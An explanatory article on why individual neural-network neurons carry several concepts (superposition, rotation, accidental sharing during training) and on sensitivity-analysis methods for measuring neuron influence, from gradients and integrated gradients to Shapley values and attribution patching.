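# Making the individual neurons of a neural network separately interpretable

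## What a neuron computes and why it often carries several concepts

A neural network, such as an image classifier, image generator or language model, is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. It contains thousands or millions of small components called neurons, which researchers would like to understand one at a time. For example, they might find that one neuron is active when a picture contains a dog and another when a sentence has a plural subject. Some neurons can be understood this way, but many cannot, because the same neuron is active for several unrelated things.

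To deal with neurons that carry several concepts, researchers have trained networks under constraints that keep each neuron to one concept, split the mixed neurons of a trained network, or learned a new set of units to read in place of the neurons. Neurons mix concepts for more than one reason, and which approach is worth trying depends on the reason.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and produces another list, and each neuron in the layer supplies one number of the new list. It does so in two steps:

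z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The weights w₁, …, wₙ set how much each input counts, and whether it counts for or against. The bias b raises or lowers the total. Training adjusts the weights and the bias. The sum z is the neuron's pre-activation, and its output a is its activation. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

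A neuron might have two inputs, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. Its activation is 1 if only the first input is present, and 0 if both are present or only the second is. So this neuron detects the first input without the second. Without the nonlinear step, stacking layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With the weights of all the neurons collected in a matrix W, the whole layer is a = ReLU(Wx + b).

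Neurons in image networks usually share weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the neurons that share those weights respond to the same pattern in different places. These neurons form a channel, and people normally interpret the channel as a whole rather than each neuron separately.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one list of numbers per token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds its result to this stream. The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the residual stream h to the neurons, σ is the nonlinear function, and W₂ maps the result back to the residual stream.

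The activations of a layer with m neurons are a list of m numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.7 of neuron 4 plus 0.7 of neuron 9. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives how far the activations extend along that direction. Every neuron in the next layer starts by computing the same kind of weighted sum, so the next layer can use a concept represented by a direction as easily as one represented by a single neuron. Nothing in the arithmetic described so far forces training to put each concept in its own neuron.

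There is decent evidence that networks represent concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites word-vector arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute every activation for any input. People still call the model a black box because these numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Barez and colleagues write that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats Chris Olah's comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The machine code is complete and it runs, but the programmer's variable names are gone, so anyone who wants to recover the algorithm has to work out what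 each variable holds. Neurons are the obvious candidates for the variables of a network.

### Polysemantic neurons

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are called polysemantic. The same network also has monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one concept, such as curves. Language models have polysemantic neurons too, including one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

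When the cat-and-car neuron activates strongly, a person who looks only at that neuron can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car. The network may still be able to distinguish them, since later layers can also use other neurons. How common this problem is varies a good deal. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in the models they had studied map cleanly to one concept, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

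People can wrongly judge the things a neuron responds to as unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) traces some of the apparent mixing in language models to single word forms with several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may simply respond to the word. A calculation can also require a neuron to combine inputs that seem unrelated. For example, a network can multiply two quantities using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires neurons that respond to x + y. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will report a neuron with two unrelated triggers, though the calculation needs their sum. Neither explanation accounts well for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

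### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

The best-known explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. If each concept has its own direction, at least one neuron must then take part in representing more than one of them. Surprisingly, a network can do this and still recover the concepts, as Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed with a very small model.

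The model compresses a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list. A feature here is one entry of an artificial input and stands in for a concept. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The formulas are

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that the model gives to feature i. The compressed list h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its value. To read a feature back, the model measures how far h extends along that feature's direction, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features weighted more heavily.

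Consider three equally important features in two dimensions. Only two directions can be at right angles in a plane, so the features have to overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the overlap between any two (their dot product) is −1/2. With the bias at zero, the readings are as follows.

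| Features present, each with value 1 | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, the reconstruction is perfect because ReLU removes the interference of −1/2 in the other two features. When two features occur together, each reduces the other's reading to 1/2. When all three occur, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. The reconstruction is worse than the table suggests when the features have unequal strengths. For example, with feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, and ReLU sets the weaker feature to 0.

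So the scheme helps only if features are rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle produces errors only when features coincide, and its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and replace the third by its average, which has an expected squared error of p − p². The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Below that, the triangle's error is smaller, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for the alternative.

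Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and it produces such arrangements without their being specified in advance. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense (nearly always present), the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It represented more features as they became sparser, and with five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the data were.

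A network can store two non-negative features, x₁ and x₂, in one dimension as their difference, h = x₁ − x₂. If at most one feature is present, ReLU(h) equals x₁ and ReLU(−h) equals x₂. A linear rule cannot separate the features this way, and its best estimate of x₁ is half of h plus a constant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the features become rarer, the ReLU reading accounts for nearly all the variance of each feature, while the best linear reading accounts for half.

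One can also ask what share of a dimension each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues define it as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the triangle each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this kind of share as a budget, which they call capacity: the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so more for one feature means less for another.

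A real layer has thousands of dimensions. Unlike a plane, a space of that size has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a layer can hold many extra concepts with a small overlap each. The limit depends on how many concepts are present at once, because their small interferences add up, and on the method used to read them. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that has to recover every combination of present features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number present at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the shortest list of features that would explain the activations, can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

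The hidden list h in this model has no nonlinear function of its own, so its entries are hardly neurons as the layer formula defines them. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer. One version had five neurons for ten features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, some neurons began to represent more than one, so the same model contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. In another version, a hidden layer of 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some secondary features, and they looked monosemantic only at their highest activations. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models,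 and it is a good reason to distrust interpretations based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

The toy models also suggest why polysemantic neurons combine such unrelated concepts. Interference between two features does harm only when they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never co-occur tend to overlap, while features that often co-occur get separate directions where there is room. Cat faces and the fronts of cars, for example, could share a neuron with little harm because they seldom appear in the same close-up.

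All this shows that superposition can happen and that it is the efficient solution when features are sparse. It is less certain whether superposition explains the neurons of large models. The circumstantial evidence is good, because a language model has to deal with an enormous number of rare things, including people who, Elhage and colleagues estimate, are named less than once in a million tokens. But superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, since they could have arisen in other ways.

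### Rotation and privileged bases

Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features to represent. It could give each feature its own neuron. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

The first neuron now carries 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Both neurons depend on both features, so both are polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so reading along w₁ gives x₁ exactly, regardless of x₂, and there is no interference for a ReLU to remove. This is polysemanticity without superposition. Polysemanticity is something an observer finds in individual neurons, while superposition is a claim about how many directions a layer uses and how they overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions, without reference to neurons.

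In some parts of a network, nothing prevents training from rotating the feature directions like this. Applying the same rotation O to every feature direction in the first toy model replaces W with OW. The output depends only on WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the rotated model gives the same output for every input. The model's axes are therefore arbitrary, and one would line up with a concept only by coincidence. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream and of word vectors.

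When a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the choice of axes matters. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Rotating the inputs to ReLU and undoing the rotation afterward can therefore change the layer's output. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The hidden neurons of an MLP block and the channels of a convolutional network have one. In such a layer, it makes sense to ask whether a neuron stands for a concept, and the architecture somewhat encourages features to line up with the neurons.

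The incentive to align features with neurons does not guarantee that a network will do so. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list as a possible cause of polysemanticity that a network may represent features with combinations of neurons even where the neurons form a privileged basis. Real networks may do this less than many people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a few active features out of many.

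### Accidents of training

Two concepts can also end up in one neuron by chance, even when the layer has plenty of spare neurons. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues worked out how this happens. The report later became a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*

A network starts with random weights, so some neuron will happen to correlate slightly more with, say, dogs than the other neurons do. Training strengthens that correlation. If there is also pressure to keep few neurons active, that neuron ends up representing the whole dog feature. If the same neuron also started out the most correlated with airplanes, it may end up representing both.

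Their model resembles the one with the triangle, except that it has no biases, each training input contains exactly one feature, and the training objective includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. For each feature, training for accurate reconstruction increases every weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature.

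When two features share a neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. If both weights are positive, the features interfere, and at least one weight shrinks to zero. If one is positive and the other negative, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, as it does for two features in one dimension, so both features stay. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision, and it produces a polysemantic neuron that training will not fix.

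With n features and m neurons, two given features share their best neuron with probability 1/m, and there are about n²/2 pairs. Half of these collisions have opposite signs, which leaves an expected n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 1,000 features in 10,000 neurons, that is 25, even though the layer has ten neurons for every feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 250,000 neurons. The experiments in the report matched the predicted trend.

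A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which two features never occur together. If they did, sharing a neuron would have a drawback, and the commenter expected the effect to shrink or vanish. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated concepts rarely occur together, and agreed that someone should measure it. They also concede that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice and are not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. It is unknown how many real polysemantic neurons come from this kind of accident.

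Other work does support the broader point that the path of training matters, not only the shortage of neurons. In another toy task, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, 2022) started training with negative biases and obtained more monosemantic neurons without losing accuracy, even with fewer neurons than features. They did not see this without the negative starting biases.

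Noise during training may also cause neurons to carry several concepts. Dropout, a common technique for reducing overfitting, switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. A network that keeps a concept in one neuron loses it whenever dropout switches off that neuron, so training tends to spread copies of the concept over several neurons. When many concepts are spread out this way, each neuron carries pieces of several. Bereska and Gavves list this redundancy as an alternative hypothesis to superposition.

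### What a remedy has to do

If a layer's features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, a rotation will separate them. For example, reversing a 45-degree turn gives each new axis one feature, without losing information or adding units. A similar change of axes may also work for redundant copies, as long as the features still have independent directions.

Rotation cannot separate features in superposition. With three features in a plane, a rotation still produces only two numbers, and the features overlap as much as before because rotation preserves the angles between them. Separating them requires more units than the layer has neurons, and a nonlinear rule that selects which few units are active on a given input. Alternatively, one can train the network not to pack its features so tightly, though it may then represent fewer of them.

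In accidental sharing, the two features lie along one line in opposite directions, so rotation will not separate them, even though the layer has unused dimensions. Widening the layer is a poor remedy because the required width grows with the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the rest of the network is unaffected, adding a little noise to the incoming weights, and training for a few more steps in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. They did not test this. They also leave open whether one can tell accidental from unavoidable sharing by looking only at the trained network, which would help in choosing a treatment.

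### Two meanings of "disentangling"

The literature uses the word "disentangling" in two ways. In the older use, researchers want a model whose internal variables each follow one factor of variation in the data, such as the rotation of an object or the lighting of a scene. To get this, they usually train a generative model, which produces images or other data from a short list of numbers. The newer use is in the study of trained networks, where Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "feature disentanglement" to mean resolving polysemanticity, or separating the concepts that share a neuron.

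Factors of variation are few, usually fewer than the model's variables, and nearly every input has all of them; every photograph, for example, has some lighting. Separating them is mostly a matter of finding the right rotation, and Elhage and colleagues describe the goal as imposing a privileged basis on a representation that has none. A language model's neurons, in contrast, share a large number of concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given sentence. A method that succeeds with a dozen factors in a dozen variables has therefore not been tested on superposition. Elhage and colleagues suspect that generative models use superposition too, and that this may be a major reason why disentangling their variables has proved so hard.

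## How sensitivity analysis measures the influence of inputs and neurons

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a neuron affects a network's output, which we can't learn just from knowing what activates the neuron. For example, a neuron might respond reliably to cat faces but have almost no effect on whether the classifier answers "cat". Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, describes sensitivity analysis as the study of how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Scientists also apply it to climate and economic models, since most of its methods need only a function they can run many times with different inputs.

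The output has to be a single number. For an image classifier this is usually the score of one label, and for a language model it may be the difference between the scores of two possible next words. Below, F(x) is that number and x₁, …, x_d are the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel.

### Gradients

The derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output F changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. It takes very little computation, because a forward pass computes the output and a single backward pass then computes every derivative, including those with respect to the activations of hidden neurons.

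It describes only tiny changes, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with this function:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect on the output. But x still matters, since setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues write that because of it, gradients tend to highlight irrelevant features of an input.

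The gradient also doesn't account for the size of an input. A common adjustment multiplies the two, giving xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ for an input or a · ∂F/∂a for a neuron with activation a. In a linear function, this product equals each term's contribution to the total. For f at x = 2 it is still 0, and for other functions it can be far too large. For example, ReLU(y − 1) has an output of 0.1 at y = 1.1, while the product is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) discuss an example of this kind and warn against using the activation alone as a measure of importance. The activation of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so it can't show whether the neuron raises or lowers the output.

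### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues propose averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because the scores of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

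A program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points, computing one gradient at each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

The scores depend on the baseline. If we start from x′ = 1 rather than 0, the score of x in the example is 0, because f(2) = f(1). With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, even if the animal's black nose is what identifies it. For text, the usual baseline sets all the numbers that represent the tokens to zero, which doesn't correspond to any possible sentence. A baseline can also be unsuitable even if its output is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that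 someone could make slight, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect those changes.

The straight line is also a choice, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend by listing properties that any attribution should have and arguing that no other path satisfies them all. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note this in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness under several other sets of assumptions, but neither their proofs nor the original argument determines which baseline to use.

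### Sobol indices and Shapley values

Integrated gradients explain the output for one input. Sobol indices describe a whole population of inputs. The user specifies a probability distribution for each input variable, draws many combinations, runs the model on them, and works out how much of the variance of the output y = F(x) comes from each variable. There are two indices per variable:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

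Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(y | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(y)

x₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except xᵢ. The first-order index Sᵢ measures how much the output, averaged over the other variables, varies with xᵢ. The total index Sᵢᵀ measures how much the output varies with xᵢ when the other variables are held fixed, so it also includes the effects that xᵢ has only in combination with them.

The product y = x₁x₂ shows how much first-order and total indices can differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then y is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Fixing either variable at either value leaves the mean of y at 0, so both first-order indices are 0. But when one variable is fixed, changing the other always flips the sign of y, so both total indices are 1. Anyone who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that neither variable matters.

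The total indices here add up to 2, since each includes the same interaction. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs or winnings fairly, divide the interaction instead. Let c(A) be the variance that a set A of variables explains by itself, Var(E[y | x_A]). The Shapley value of variable i is

vᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] · [c(A ∪ {i}) − c(A)]

where the sum runs over every set A that doesn't contain i. In other words, we add the variables one at a time in a random order and take the average increase when i joins. In the product example, the variable that comes first adds nothing and the one that comes last adds 1. Each comes last half the time, so each gets 1/2.

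The same formula can also explain a single output if c(A) is the change in output when the inputs in A have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The resulting Shapley values can differ from the attributions that integrated gradients give. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because it is always the smaller input along the line from the baseline, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

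The number of sets doubles with each additional variable, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for inputs as large as images. Even one random ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 model runs. These runs also feed the network mixtures of the image and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

Correlated inputs cause problems for both methods. Suppose y = x₁ and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. We can then predict y exactly from x₂, so the first-order index of x₂ is 1, although the function never uses x₂. The total index of x₁ is 0, because x₁ can't vary once x₂ is fixed. Shapley values still add up to the total variance here, which is why people often recommend them for dependent inputs. But they assign half of that variance to x₂, so a positive score doesn't prove that the model uses the variable.

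### Ablation

Ablation replaces the activation of a unit and runs the rest of the network again. If r is the replacement value, the effect is

F(a) − F(a with aⱼ replaced by r)

Setting the replacement value r to 0 removes the unit entirely, while setting it to the unit's average activation removes only the information in its variation. This choice can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a unit's activation a is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the output is F = a − 10. On an input where a is 11, replacing it with 0 changes the output from 1 to −10, an effect of 11. Replacing it with the average, 10, changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The extra 10 in the first measurement comes from the unit's average activation, which is the same for every input.

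Replacing a unit's activation with its average can also mislead. A unit that always outputs either 0 or 10 might average 5, a value the later layers never received from it during training. If the output drops after an ablation, the network may have relied on the unit, or its later layers may be responding to a state that no real input produces. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* lists this among the recognised flaws of explanation methods. One proposed remedy is to remove the features and retrain the network so that it adapts to their absence, but the result then describes a different network.

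Removing units one at a time also misses redundancy. If F = max(a₁, a₂) and both activations are 1, ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A Shapley calculation averages each unit's effect over both orders of removal, which gives each unit a value of 1/2.

### Attribution patching

Researchers can avoid artificial replacement values by taking the activation from another real input. For example, they might run a language model on a sentence about Paris and on the same sentence about Rome, copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes. This is called activation patching. If the activation changes from a to a + δ, and M is the output as a function of that activation, then the effect is

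Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each unit needs its own run. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, this means hundreds of thousands of runs per sentence. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a single gradient:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ

This treats M as a straight line, so it has the same problem with saturation as any gradient. Suppose f is the rest of the network after some neuron. Changing the activation from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0 × (−2) = 0. Changing it from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

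Overestimates of that size occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and true effects for the connections of a language model and finds that the two are weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. For one badly overestimated connection, the output curve flattens along the way, as f does. Missed effects are arguably worse, because a researcher who uses the estimates to choose which units to examine will never look at the units left out. *AtP* (2024) traces some of these misses to saturation in the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and others to units whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel out, so that a small error in either makes the total look like zero.

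How large the errors are depends on the model and task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations and looked at the five components with the largest true effects in each. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They then corrected the estimate by including the curvature of M:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H contains the second derivatives. The correction needs one more backward pass, and in the best case it reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On one task with the small model Pythia-410M, it increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a single step. Dividing the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%. A correction based only on the neuron's own nonlinear function was worse than no correction, since most of the curvature comes from later layers. The method also relies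 on the network being smooth, so it would not help with f, which has no curvature on either side of its kink.

On a given prompt, many neurons' estimates have errors with the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use this pattern to correct the estimates. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, some chosen as a sample and the others because their estimates were largest, and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates, but most of the error remained.

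The table compares the methods on f at x = 2, with 0 as the baseline or replacement value where a method needs one.

| Method | Result for f | Cost in model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | One forward and one backward pass for all units |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | The same |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Sobol indices | 1 (the only input explains all the variance) | Thousands to millions of forward passes |
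| Shapley value | 1 | 2^d for an exact result, or d per sampled ordering |
| Ablation by zero | 1 | One forward pass per unit |
| Activation patching, from 2 to 0 | −1 | One forward pass per unit |
| Attribution patching, from 2 to 0 | 0 | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all units |

### Conductance and Neuron Shapley

Ablation and patching act on hidden units directly. Integrated gradients start from the inputs, but Dhamdhere and colleagues extend them to a hidden neuron y by counting only the part of each input's influence that passes through it. They call the result conductance:

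Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). An earlier measure, internal influence, averages ∂F/∂y along the path but leaves out how y itself changes, so it can have the wrong sign. For example, if y = −x and F = y, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, which matches this change, but its internal influence is +1.

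Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the input moves away from the baseline. Standard software can compute this without special gradient operations.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 images and an Inception network with 5,484 filters (their term for channels). They ablated the filters with the highest scores one by one and compared the scores with the resulting drops in output. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing a single filter is much like taking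 a gradient with a larger step. Conductance did better at selecting filters to tell classes of images apart. Classifiers using five filters chosen by conductance reached an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 57% for filters chosen by activation times gradient. When they ablated filters starting from the highest conductance, the network's answer changed after an average of only 3.7 ablations.

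There is no independent record of how important each neuron is, so each of these tests compares one measure with another. Tan notes that randomising many of a network's parameters leaves the results of some explanation methods much the same. Those results can hardly describe what the network learned.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) score filters with Shapley values, which depend on how much a filter contributes when combined with different sets of other filters. Calculating these values exactly is impossible for a network of realistic size, so they find the highest-scoring filters with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses earlier samples to decide where to sample next. Removing the top 30 filters from Inception-v3 effectively destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also used the method to find filters responsible for biased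 predictions in face recognition, and suggest removing such filters as a quick repair.

### A study of specialised neurons

Sensitivity analysis can also treat a neuron's activation as the output to be explained, rather than as a cause of the network's answer. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, did this for three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. Their input variables were alterations to whole images rather than pixels. One set included erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting the pixels, removing colour and blurring. The other included changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, flipping horizontally, rotating and blurring locally. They also used as variables the class of the image, whether it came from the training data, and the order of the alterations.

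For the Sobol indices, they applied all the alterations in a set with independent random settings. For the Shapley values, they also switched each alteration on or off at random. An alteration's settings then depend on whether it is on, so the usual Sobol decomposition no longer holds. AlexNet alone required between two and five million altered images per set for each type of index, but a single run yields the activations of all the neurons.

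As expected of a classifier, sensitivity to the class of the image increased with depth, while the influence of the alterations generally declined. Surprisingly, some units deep in the networks remained sensitive to simple changes. One channel in AlexNet responded mainly to the loss of colour and to changes in saturation, and one near the end of VGG11 responded to erased rectangles. These units did not necessarily have the most variable activations. The order of the alterations had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it mattered only in combination with other variables, as in the product example.

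Kharyuk and colleagues tested the scores by scaling the networks' activations according to their sensitivity to one alteration. They expected this to disturb the networks' handling of images with that alteration most. This often happened with Shapley values and first-order indices for blurring, loss of colour, erasing and hue. It didn't happen for horizontal flips, and the colour changes were hard to tell apart. Total indices mostly didn't produce the expected effect.

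Kharyuk and colleagues also looked for classes that were sensitive to an alteration. The first-order indices of AlexNet's last layer ranked "screen", "television" and "monitor" as the classes most sensitive to erased rectangles, which makes sense because these objects are rectangular. When the researchers amplified the activations most sensitive to erasing, AlexNet named the sensitive classes more often. The overlap between its top five answers and the top five sensitive classes averaged 0.14; one shared class would give 0.11. In VGG11 the overlap was almost zero. The Shapley values for the same AlexNet layer identified "rock python" and "magnetic compass" instead. The study makes a reasonable case that units differ in what they are sensitive to, but the labels it gives to particular units and classes are tentative.

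### What an influence score leaves open

A channel that is sensitive to the loss of colour might detect ripe strawberries, fire engines, or both, rather than colour itself, since removing colour would affect its activation in each case. Kharyuk and colleagues define specialisation by the share of variance that each alteration explains, and channels that detect unrelated concepts can have the same share.

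Scores for a neuron's effect on the output also don't show whether the neuron responds to one feature or several. For example, one neuron might respond only to cat faces, and another to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If both have an activation of 1 on a photograph of a cat and a weight of 2 in the "cat" score, then both have a gradient of 2. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients from a baseline where the neuron is inactive, and the effect of zero ablation are also 2 for both. Averaging over many photographs doesn't help, because an average effect of 1 could come from a neuron that matters for cats in half of the images, or from one that matters for cats in a quarter of them and for cars in another quarter.

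A person has to look at the inputs to work out what an influential neuron responds to. Dhamdhere and colleagues found filters with high conductance for several pictures with different labels, and by viewing the pictures they concluded that one filter responded to glare and another to red areas. They used the conductance values to choose which filters to examine, but those values would have been just as high if the pictures had had nothing in common.

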